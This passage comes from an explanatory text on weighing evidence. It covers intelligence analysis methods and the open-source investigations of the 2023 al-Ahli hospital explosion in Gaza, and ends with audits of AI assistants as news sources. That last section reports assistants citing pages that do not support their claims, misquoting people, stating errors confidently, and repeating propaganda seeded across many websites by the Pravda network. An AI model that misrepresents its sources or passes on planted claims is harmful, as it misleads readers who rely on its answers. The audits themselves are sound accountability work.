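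Next they averaged the corrected figures of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Most of the benefit came from the first few analysts. Adding a second and a third clearly helped, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent. This had helped in earlier studies, but here it was slightly worse than a plain average.

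Averaging was appropriate here because the analysts, like Obama's advisers, all had the same information.

The 61% improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by about 13 points, so much of the improvement came from pulling inflated and scattered figures back towards the middle. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated figures by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' figures also put the tribes in a better order, which averaging random figures did not do. The order improved as the group grew, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that their individual errors had hidden.

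Even so, the average estimate from 50 trained people was only about as accurate as an estimate based on the tribes' shares of the population. These corrections can remove arithmetic errors and some individual quirks, but they can't supply evidence that everybody has overlooked. If all the analysts had believed a fabricator like Curveball, averaging their estimates would not have removed the mistake.

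Training in probability may do more to improve analysts' reasoning. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which only 53% of intelligence analysts always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief instruction in Bayesian reasoning, using diagrams that break a population into numbers of cases, 83% did.

### The case for structured techniques

Supporters of ACH can cite a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart, which concluded that the method was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the experiments available at the time were small, often lacked a suitable comparison group and rarely measured accuracy. They report that intelligence trainers often tell them that agencies can't simply do nothing, and that ACH at least does no harm. The experiments don't establish that ACH does harm, since accuracy and consistency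 were only slightly worse with it and the differences could be due to chance. But a course that takes up analysts' time should have a demonstrated benefit, and agencies have alternatives, such as averaging.

The Canadian graduates and the law students were novices working on short, tidy puzzles, which is a common complaint about these experiments. But the British analysts had taken a real course, based on a handbook that Heuer co-wrote, immediately before the test. If that isn't enough training, then the courses that agencies give aren't enough either. The experiments have also varied the material. Cheikes and colleagues used 60 items, some of them conflicting expert opinions, and Karvetski and Mandel used vague words and graded informants. None of this resembles months of work on a single case, so analysts with years of practice may still gain something from ACH, though experienced analysts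 gained nothing in the small experiment on the Iowa explosion.

Mandel and colleagues argue that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is persuasive for combining evidence, which gets harder when the probabilities are unknown, but less so for the parts of ACH that the easy problems left out. In all the experiments whose tasks are described here, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, although listing them is Heuer's first step. Analysts' neglect of a hypothesis caused much of the error over both Nosenko and Iraq. A matrix would have helped them only if it had led them to add the missing hypothesis.

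The experiments also didn't include deception. The detained man had taken truth serum, and the informants in the graffiti cases might be mistaken, but nobody had planted them. So none of these tests shows whether ACH makes people more likely to suspect a planted source, which was one of Heuer's reasons for developing it.

Heuer also valued ACH as a way for analysts to work together. The participants in these experiments worked alone, so the experiments didn't test that use. According to Mandel and colleagues, an earlier study of groups using ACH had no comparison group.

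The written record is probably the best reason to keep the matrix. A shared table would have shown Bagley and Solie that much of their dispute depended on the microphones. Such a record can be valuable even if it doesn't make the person who writes it more accurate. This is a reason to write down how each item bears on each hypothesis, but not to add up the minus signs. A table of rough probabilities would leave the same record. A colleague could see from it that one analyst thought the chlorine contract was twenty times as likely if the closure was permanent, while another thought it was only twice as likely.

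Researchers could test what defenders of ACH value most by giving teams of analysts a file of raw reports, including some from a planted source, without telling them the possible explanations. Half the teams would use ACH and half would write an ordinary assessment. The researchers could then compare how many teams in each group thought of deception, and how often a fresh reader found the mistakes in their work.

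## The al-Ahli hospital explosion, October 2023

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed and injured people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, blamed an Israeli air strike. The Israeli military blamed a rocket that Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, had fired towards Israel. Foreign newsrooms could not send investigators to the site, so they compared the two explanations using photographs and videos that anyone could obtain, a practice called open-source investigation. They published their analyses, several of which relied on the same few seconds of television footage.

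### The first headlines

The New York Times ran a large headline across the top of its website: "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry ..." (quoted in Poynter, 2023). The headline named its source, but that source was a party to the war, and nobody outside Gaza had checked the claim. The paper later replaced "strike" with "blast", as Lawfare recounts, and then reported that Israelis and Palestinians blamed each other.

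On 23 October the paper's editors wrote that the early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. They admitted that they should have taken more care with the initial presentation (Nieman Lab, 2023). Le Monde made a similar apology two days later.

The figure of 500 dead seems to have come from a misreading of a single source. The journalist David Zweig traced it to an Arabic post by Al Jazeera that reported more than 500 "victims", a word that included the injured. The ministry later reported 471 killed and 342 injured.

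BBC correspondent Jon Donnison said on air that Israel was investigating, but that given the size of the explosion it was "hard to see what else this could be" other than an Israeli air strike. The remark drew criticism (Michigan Public, 2023). In a statement published by Israel National News, the BBC accepted that it had been wrong to speculate, but noted that Donnison had never reported the explosion as an Israeli strike.

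Donnison's reason was that he had never seen rockets from Gaza cause explosions on this scale. That is evidence against a rocket whose warhead exploded after a normal flight, but much weaker evidence against one that crashed soon after launch with fuel on board. RUSI's *Gaza hospital* (2023) excerpts a BBC News report in which two experts thought that leftover rocket fuel might explain the fire. Donnison had left out this possibility, just as CIA officers had neglected the possibility that Nosenko was a genuine defector who lied about himself.

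### How investigators read the footage

Investigators find where a video was filmed by matching buildings and other landmarks in it with maps and satellite images. The Associated Press's *AP analysis* traced Al Jazeera's footage of the explosion to an upper floor of the building that houses the channel's Gaza bureau, less than a mile from the hospital. It used other buildings in the frame to confirm that the larger blast was in the direction of the hospital. Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) used a video from Instagram to locate what appeared to be the point of impact.

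Investigators then work out when a video was recorded, either from a clock on the screen or by finding the same flash in several recordings. This can reveal that the video shows a different event. Israel's official account on X posted a video as proof that the rocket came from Gaza, but removed it after Aric Toler of the New York Times noticed that its timestamps were at least 40 minutes later than the explosion.

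A single camera shows the direction of a light in the night sky but not its distance, so a rocket over the hospital and a missile several kilometres behind it can appear in the same place. A camera elsewhere gives a second line of sight, and the object must be where the two lines cross. In *Israeli Disinformation*, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, explains how it used the lights of Gaza City as fixed points to remove the movement of a hand-held camera, then combined this footage with a second video to calculate a missile's position in each frame.

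Craters and blast damage help identify the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) used photogrammetry to measure the crater from photographs and found that it was about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 30 to 40 deep. The organisation also examined the marks around the crater, because some guided missiles carry ready-made fragments that leave a uniform pattern.

Sound can also provide evidence. In a video filmed 160 metres from the hospital, Human Rights Watch heard a munition with a motor, such as a rocket or missile. Investigators can look for the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a source of sound moves towards or away from a listener. The research group Earshot, working with Channel 4 News, used this effect to conclude that the munition came from the east. An acoustics expert told CNN that the pitch showed the object was moving, but not in which direction.

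The crater didn't settle the munition's direction either. Forensic Architecture thought it had come from the northeast, the Wall Street Journal from the east and French military intelligence from the south, while CNN found the scorch marks consistent with a rocket from the southwest. Competent analysts reached such different conclusions from the same small crater that none of their answers deserves much weight.

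### An Israeli weapon or a rocket from Gaza

"An Israeli strike" could mean any of several weapons with very different effects, so the table separates a large bomb from smaller munitions. Its judgments are a rough reading of the public evidence, mostly from Human Rights Watch and AP.

| Evidence | Large Israeli bomb | Smaller Israeli shell or missile | Misfired rocket from Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
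| A crater less than a metre long, with the buildings still standing | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| The sound of a motor before the blast | Unlikely | Likely for a missile, unlikely for a shell | Likely |
| A large fireball and burnt-out cars | Unlikely | Unlikely unless fuel on the site caught fire | Likely if the rocket still had fuel |
| Rockets leaving Gaza 43 seconds earlier | A coincidence, though barrages were frequent | A coincidence, though barrages were frequent | Expected |
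| Israeli jets and explosions nearby | Expected | Likely | A coincidence, though bombing was frequent |
| No fragment of the munition made public | Surprising | Surprising | Less surprising |

The evidence against a large bomb is strong. Human Rights Watch called such a bomb "highly unlikely". More than two dozen munitions experts told the Washington Post that the damage did not fit an air strike.

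A smaller Israeli weapon is harder to exclude. Specialists told Le Monde that the damage could fit some missiles that Israel fires from helicopters or drones. The analysts in AFP's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) did not definitively rule out any scenario. In posts quoted by the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, Forensic Architecture judged the crater too large for the missiles that Israeli drones commonly use and more consistent with an artillery shell. It said it could not be certain without more material evidence.

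Human Rights Watch found that the sound did not match a shell's and that the crater lacked the furrow and sideways spray a shell leaves when it lands at a low angle. If Forensic Architecture's case against drone missiles and Human Rights Watch's case against shells are both right, few of the weapons Israel usually uses could explain the explosion. But both groups relied on recordings, and neither had a weapon fragment to test.

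Supporters of the rocket explanation can point to a barrage launched about five kilometres southwest of the hospital, in which AP counted at least 17 rockets. Research based on Israeli data suggests that 10 to 20% of rockets from Gaza fail. Even at a 10% failure rate, there is an 83% chance that at least one of 17 rockets will fail, assuming failures are independent. A failure would therefore be unsurprising, but this doesn't show that any rocket hit the hospital. The rockets disappear from view soon after launch, and no public video shows one reaching the car park.

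In a study published in February 2024, Forensic Architecture challenged the idea that unspent rocket fuel caused the fire. The group tracked all 17 visible rockets and found that they stopped burning about four kilometres west of the hospital, after travelling similar distances at similar speeds. An anonymous rocket expert told the group this meant the rockets had used up their fuel. If so, the fireball is no longer evidence for a rocket from this barrage over an Israeli shell, since either would have needed another source of fuel to produce it. Human Rights Watch had suggested that burning propellant spread to fuel or other flammable material on the site, and it found a gas cylinder in one of the cars. The tracking does not rule out a rocket that broke up after its motor had burned out, or one that no camera recorded.

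The missing fragments count against Hamas's account. A witness told Human Rights Watch that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had taken all the shrapnel. One Hamas official said the world would soon see the remnants, while another said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Substantial parts of a munition normally survive an explosion, and Hamas had an obvious reason to display an Israeli one. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Hamas would fail to display the remains if they came from an Israeli weapon, and a 90% chance if they came from a Palestinian rocket. Its failure would then favour the rocket by a likelihood ratio of 3. Hamas's Bassam Naim told Human Rights Watch that the fighting had slowed the ministry's investigation, an excuse that was more convincing in November 2023 than it is now.

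Israel also withheld evidence by declining to give the New York Times logs of its military activity in the area, though an army at war might refuse such a request whether or not it was responsible for the explosion.

Palestinian officials and their supporters also cite earlier events. Israel had ordered hospitals in northern Gaza to evacuate, and the Anglican archbishop whose church runs al-Ahli said it had received at least three telephone warnings. On 14 October, part of an artillery flare shell, of a type that only Israel is known to use in this conflict, had struck the hospital's cancer centre. According to Forensic Architecture, the World Health Organization had reported 51 attacks on medical facilities in the ten days before the explosion. This history makes an Israeli strike on a hospital less surprising. But rockets from Gaza had also fallen short and killed Palestinians, including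 at least a dozen in 2022, according to AP. These earlier events affect how likely each explanation seems before the evidence from the explosion is examined, but they don't show what hit the car park.

### One clip, many analyses

Al Jazeera was filming the Gaza skyline live when a bright object climbed, changed course and burst in the air. Seconds later the camera recorded the explosion at the hospital. On CNN and the BBC, an Israeli military spokesman held up a still from the broadcast and said it showed the rocket responsible.

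On 21 October AP called the clip a "key video" and concluded that the object was a rocket from Gaza, part of which had most likely crashed into the hospital grounds. Half a dozen experts agreed. AP acknowledged that no definitive proof linked the burst to the explosion, and that the videos did not appear to show anything falling to the ground. CNN and the Wall Street Journal reached similar conclusions the same day. A reader could have counted three news organizations, several experts and the Israeli military as separate support for the same account of the clip.

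Three days later, *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (Toler, Willis and colleagues, 2023) matched the clip with five other videos, traced the object to a launch point in Israel, near Nahal Oz, and found that it had exploded near the border, about two miles from the hospital. The Washington Post, Le Monde, Human Rights Watch and Forensic Architecture also concluded that the object had not caused the blast, and most of them thought it was probably an Israeli interceptor, a missile that destroys incoming rockets.

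Forensic Architecture's figures make it hard to connect the object with the hospital blast. The object burst at an altitude of 5 kilometres, 5.7 kilometres from the hospital, eight seconds before the blast. A fragment in free fall would have needed 31 seconds to reach the ground. To reach the hospital in eight seconds, it would have had to travel at more than 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound.

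Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributed the changes of course in the clip to a rocket whose steering surfaces had failed and which then broke up, according to RUSI's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023). Forensic Architecture took the same changes as a sign of a guided interceptor. A sharp turn fits both readings, so it does little to help choose between them. The launch point would help, but a single camera in Gaza could not reveal it.

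AP's experts were all judging the same footage, so even if each reached their view alone, they were likely to share any error it caused, like Barnett's observers who all watch the same chicken. AP needed footage from another location to check their view. Hours after its article appeared, an analyst on X pointed to a livestream from Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, which showed that the object was much farther from the hospital than it had seemed.

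Al Jazeera had already used footage from the Tel Aviv area on 19 October, but it mistook the object for a rocket from Gaza that Israel's air defences had destroyed. Since it saw no later launch from Gaza, it found "no grounds" for blaming a failed rocket. That argument was also invalid once the object turned out to be Israeli, so misreadings of the same clip had supported both sides.

The effect of losing the clip differed from one investigator to another.

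| Who | Use of the clip | Position without it |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Key video | A rocket from Gaza is still most likely |
| CNN | Seemed to show a rocket from Gaza | Little prospect of an answer without an investigation on the ground |
| US intelligence | Main focus, with intercepts and images of the site | Assessment unchanged |
| New York Times | Rejected as evidence of the cause | A failed rocket is plausible, but the cause is unknown |
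| Human Rights Watch | Set aside as a likely interceptor | An apparent rocket, with the firer not established |

The Washington Post's *Gaza hospital blast evidence shows it was caused by rocket, not airstrike* also did not use the clip as evidence of a failed rocket. It relied on the damage and the barrage, and its experts said a rocket from that barrage could have reached the hospital in time. Le Monde agreed that this was possible but said no evidence proved it. A misfired rocket therefore remained a possible cause, even though the claim that the clip showed it breaking up had been rejected.

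AP explained its change in *AP releases new analysis of video of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* and said its original assessment still held. But someone who had relied on the clip should have become less confident. Suppose the other evidence favoured a rocket by 3 to 1 and the clip, as first understood, multiplied those odds by 5. The probability of a rocket would have been 94% with the clip and 75% without it. "Most likely" describes both figures, so the wording could stay the same even if the case for a rocket became much weaker.

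AP also continued to cite a video from the Israeli border community of Netiv Ha'asara, which it said showed the barrage followed by the hospital explosion. Le Monde had reported on 25 October that this video showed a different blast, more than 20 seconds earlier. The Wall Street Journal had used the same video. AP had other evidence of the barrage, so this error mattered less than the first, but it shows that discarding one shared video does not make the remaining analyses independent.

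### The governments' assessments

The governments that supported the rocket explanation expressed different degrees of certainty. France's military intelligence directorate called a misfired rocket the most probable cause, and Britain's prime minister called it likely. Canada had "a high degree of confidence" that Israel had not struck the hospital, and thought an errant rocket was the more likely cause.

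Journalists gave inconsistent accounts of the American position. The Washington Post reported that US agencies had high confidence that an Israeli air strike was not to blame, but low confidence that Palestinian fighters had launched the rocket. NBC News reported that the agencies had high confidence in both conclusions, and low confidence only that Islamic Jihad was the group responsible. The difference matters because evidence against an Israeli air strike does not necessarily show who caused the explosion.

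These governments were not fully independent sources. American officials relied partly on intercepted conversations that Israel had supplied. They said they had authenticated the intercepts, but the speakers were Hamas members discussing what they believed had happened, and may have been repeating what others had told them. France used intelligence from other countries as well as its own. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secret evidence the allies shared, a problem that also arose over Iraq.

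Israel also published a recording of what it said were two Hamas operatives blaming Islamic Jihad. Earshot concluded that somebody had combined two separately recorded channels. American officials said their assessment used a different recording. Doubts about the published recording therefore don't refute the American assessment, but the public can't check the recording those officials used.

### What is still disputed

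Later testimony has not settled the cause. In an October 2024 report by Forensic Architecture, Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was in the hospital, recalled clean cuts and amputations that he thought pointed to a fragmentation weapon. He said fragments had caused most of the injuries he saw. A nurse at al-Shifa hospital, which received the wounded, had told Human Rights Watch that most had second- or third-degree burns. The two may have seen different patients. Israel has reported that a captured Islamic Jihad spokesman said his group was responsible, but a prisoner under interrogation might say this whether or not it was true.

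The death toll remains uncertain too. Al-Shifa's director estimated 250 deaths, and American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300, with low confidence. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the Gaza health ministry's count of 471, which it thought was out of proportion to the visible damage.

Naim used the death toll to argue against a Palestinian rocket, saying that none he knew of could have killed so many people. A French official instead doubted the toll of 471, because a rocket of the apparent size could hardly have killed that many. Someone who lowers their estimate of the toll because the weapon was probably a small rocket cannot then use the lower estimate as new evidence for a small rocket. Human Rights Watch thought that one of the larger rockets from Gaza could have killed many people if it still had propellant when it hit a crowded courtyard, so even a high toll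 would not rule out such a rocket.

No independent on-site investigation appears to have been published by 2026, and neither Hamas nor Islamic Jihad has produced an identifiable fragment. Human Rights Watch has asked both sides to release the evidence they hold. Medical records could show how many victims had burns and how many had fragment wounds, and an unpublished video might show the munition's approach. A fragment with a reliable record of where it was found would probably be more useful than another expert opinion on the same videos.

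## AI assistants as sources for news

People can now ask an AI assistant what caused the al-Ahli explosion. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are products that run on a language model and often search the web before answering. The assistant did not witness the explosion or interview anyone, so it composes its answer from the pages it finds and from what its model retained in training. It may blend an early article that relied on Al Jazeera's clip with a later one that rejected the clip. The links under the answer are meant to show where each claim came from, but some lead to pages that don't contain the claim.

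An assistant's answer is at best like a press round-up, and it is weaker evidence than the articles it draws on because the assistant may misreport them. Suppose a local paper has a 95% chance of reporting that the swimming pool is closing if that is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. The paper's report then has a likelihood ratio of 19. If an assistant reports the paper's account correctly 80% of the time and reverses it the other 20%, its answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, so readers get much stronger evidence by opening the article.

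Few people seem to open the original sources behind a chatbot's news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarizes a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news every week and only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the sources. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots, so the share among those who do may be higher.

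### The broadcasters' audit

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 core questions, chosen from ones their audiences had asked. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. The journalists did not know which assistant had produced which answer, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

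| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and the four assistants differed little on this. The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini. Without it, the rate of sourcing problems would have been about 18%, and about 34% of answers would have had a significant problem of any kind.

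The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source without linking to it. For example, it wrote "according to CBC News" above five links, none of which led to CBC. Evaluators found incorrect or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Ordinary users seldom ask for a particular outlet's material, so they would probably see this fault less often.

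The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. This is a reason to look at the examples they printed, many of which readers can check, rather than ignore the study.

The BBC had run a smaller version six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The first round mostly used paid products and the second only free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The products have changed a great deal since the 2025 tests.

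### Wrong facts, missing sources and empty citations

An AI assistant's answer can be false, give no source, or cite a source that doesn't support it, and readers need a different check for each problem.

Many of the false answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Copilot also told a BBC evaluator that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but it based its answer on a BBC article from 2006. The article was real, so a reader would have had to notice its date to catch the error.

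Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. Such answers may be correct, but like an anonymous tip, they give the reader no source to check.

Citations that don't support the answer are harder to spot. Perplexity said that Tagesschau, a German news programme, had described Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited item contained no such description. When asked why the Gulf of Mexico should become the Gulf of America, it listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called these "ceremonial citations". If an assistant attaches links whether or not they support its claims, the number of links is almost no evidence for those claims (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

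Perplexity made a different mistake. It found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Bernstein had similarly treated a lawyer's silence as confirmation. A source's silence is evidence against an event only if the source would probably have reported the event if it had happened.

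### Testing citations directly

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported a test of sourcing alone. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked the tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. This should have been easy, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

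The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong. Grok 3 got 94% wrong, and 154 of its 200 links led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, so readers could learn little from its tone about which answers were correct. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined fewer queries.

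The AI assistants sometimes linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. A reader who later found the original might take it for a second source. The toolkit that accompanies the BBC/EBU audit lists misattributing such copies and inventing links as separate errors.

The Tow Center ran each query only once, although assistants can answer the same question differently each time. It also tested them on tracing excerpts, which few people use assistants to do. Its result is strong evidence that the tools of early 2025 could not reliably identify a source, but weaker evidence of how often they got the news itself wrong.

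### Tests of false claims, and the audits of 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly asks AI assistants about false claims circulating online. The Decoder reported that in August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the false claim ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's assistant, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. These percentages are consistent with 30 questions per assistant, which would put Claude and Gemini only two answers apart.

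Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, but now repeated 47% of them. A likely reason is that assistants no longer declined to answer. BBC/EBU cite NewsGuard's finding that the share of questions assistants left unanswered fell from 31% to zero in that year, as they began searching the web. In the broadcasters' own audit, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 assistants on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the assistants repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard asks only about claims that it already knows to be false and that somebody is spreading, so this rate does not apply to all answers about the news.

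In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Assistants may have improved since the January test, but the two tests used different questions, so the difference in results could also come from the choice of claims.

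In 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about ordinary public affairs. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore concerned bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively than facts.

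Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July and reached a milder verdict. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right and generally did not repeat well-established falsehoods. But some were wrong on one day and right on another. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

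One error did not come from a faulty source. Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and on 4 August it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who had arrived on 1 August. A reader who looked up the two starting figures might have felt reassured, because both were real. Only someone who repeated the calculation or found the official half-year total would have caught the mistake.

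### One claim, followed to its source

Suppose a reporter asks an assistant how accurate AI answers about the news are. The assistant replies that 30% of them have major accuracy problems and links to a Gizmodo article about the broadcasters' audit.

She opens the article, which gives 30% for major accuracy problems, "a very close second" to the 31% for sourcing. The citation supports the text, and a reporter who stopped checking here would print the figure.

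But Gizmodo is describing someone else's study, so she reads the original. The study gives the figure for accuracy as 20%. Gizmodo probably didn't just mistype the number, since 20% is not a close second to 31%. She also learns that the answers came from free products in mid-2025, and that the 45% in many headlines includes answers whose only serious fault was a bad or missing link.

She can quickly find more pages that give the right figure. The page for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives it as a fifth, and Advanced Television gives 20%. These pages confirm that she has read the report correctly, but they can't show whether the journalists rated the answers correctly, because both figures come from the same ratings.

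She needs a second source that has run its own tests of AI assistants. Forum AI and Full Fact have, but their questions, products and definitions of an error differed from the broadcasters', so neither can confirm the 20%. Their results support the weaker claim that separate groups of testers have kept finding factual errors and that the rate depends heavily on the questions. She could print that and give the 20% as the broadcasters' finding for mid-2025.

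### How assistants take part in circular reporting

Circular reporting can arise here unintentionally. Of 108 sources that ChatGPT cited in its answers to Radio-Canada, 58% were Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia relies on news reports, so an answer that cites both a newspaper and a Wikipedia article may be citing the newspaper twice.

Since February 2026, Full Fact has asked AI assistants about the claims it is checking just before it publishes its own articles, partly to see how its work affects their answers. Some assistants misidentified footage as coming from Iran or Israel, and accepted a fake council poster as official. If an assistant's answer becomes correct after Full Fact publishes, the assistant may well be repeating Full Fact, so a reporter should not count the answer as independent confirmation.

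Propagandists can also exploit the process. They publish a false claim on many websites, an assistant's search finds the pages, and the assistant presents the claim with links that look like corroboration. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Euronews (2025) reported that six assistants, among them Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, had repeated one false claim as fact, and that several had linked to the network's sites. Someone who consulted all six would have heard six answers that might go back to a single fabrication. (Whether a second assistant is worth asking depends on how far its errors are related to those of the first.)

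Generative AI makes it easier to plant propaganda online where AI assistants will find it. NPR found that at least one pro-Kremlin site had increased its output as propagandists used AI to write more. An assistant may then cite a page that another language model wrote and that can't be traced to any witness or document.

The Pravda network's influence is disputed. A count of its sites or articles measures only how much it publishes. Tests like NewsGuard's show that AI assistants can repeat propagandists' claims, but the tests are built around those claims, so they cannot show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

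The cause is also uncertain. The number of pages may have influenced the models or the search engines they use. Or there may be nothing else to find, because reliable outlets seldom write about an obscure false claim until it has spread. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the assistants about subjects that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly. The network's pages should still turn up in the answers if their volume is responsible, but should largely disappear if the problem is a lack of other pages. If the second explanation is right, newsrooms could remedy the problem by publishing corrections early.

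### Newsroom rules and invented quotations

The Associated Press tells its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. An assistant's output is then like the tips Woodward and Bernstein got from unknown callers, which could suggest where to look but didn't count as a source. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* lists the AP's standards among the models other newsrooms have turned to. The editors and policy experts interviewed for the article agreed that a written policy is not enough without training and some form of oversight.

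Quotations need particular care because a quotation is supposed to give the speaker's exact words. In the broadcasters' audit, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with them. For example, a British union leader had said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000, but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions". Such an error is easy to miss because the meaning is close to the original.

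The New York Times made a similar error in 2026, when it printed an AI tool's summary of Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader (Tobitt, 2026, *AI journalism mistakes*). Like the Post's story about Haldeman, the quotation may have been right in substance, but it attributed words to someone who had not said them. The Times did not check the quotation against a recording or transcript. Asking an expert whether it sounded like Poilievre would not have helped, since a good summary would sound like him too.

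Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* failed because it lacked the same check. Within days of its publication in May 2026, Times reporter Ben Mullin asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) admits that 26 quotations did not hold up, including one that journalist Kara Swisher never said. The book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

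Rosenbaum explains that he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations without a source, but missed some that read well. He believes that an AI tool had "fixed" quotations in the manuscript. He is defending his reputation, but the pattern he describes is plausible. Editors who look for awkward or broken passages will not find an invented quotation that reads smoothly. To find it, someone had to compare each quotation with its source or ask the speaker, as Rosenbaum did with Swisher for the new edition.

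In the same article, Rosenbaum says he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he quotes its reply. ChatGPT's replies are not official OpenAI statements, so this one is poor evidence of the company's position.

### When the reference material is fabricated

The advice to go back to the original document works only if the document is genuine. In *Holding the Line*, a report that grew out of a workshop held by Princeton and New York University, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) warn that AI tools can now produce convincing websites, records and voices at little cost, so "establishing one fact increasingly means establishing the facts beneath it". A reporter who checks a claim against an organization's website may first have to confirm that the organization exists, and one who telephones a witness may have to confirm that the witness is human.

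Some publications have bought articles from writers who did not exist. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious only when the name on an invoice did not match the byline, and Wired had uncovered a fake freelance writer in the same way. The invoice was useful because it was separate from the emails and text that the impostor had prepared.

Schellmann and colleagues distinguish authentication from verification. Authenticating a photograph means establishing that it is genuine, for example that a camera took it and no AI tool generated it, while verifying it means establishing that it shows what people say it shows. A genuine photograph of a missile fragment outside a school does not prove that the missile was Iranian or that it fell there. Similarly, the video that Israel's account posted after the al-Ahli explosion could be authentic and still show a later event.

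One way to authenticate an image is to record its history. Under the C2PA standard, named after the coalition of companies and newsrooms behind it, a supporting camera attaches a cryptographically protected record to each picture, and later edits are added to it. A news organization that tried the standard found that its photo software removed the record. After the supplier fixed this, the organization's publishing system still removed the record before publication. Social media platforms also regularly strip such data. Photographers in hostile places may choose cameras without C2PA because a government could use the record to track them. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, point out that the most dangerous reporting can therefore look the least verified.

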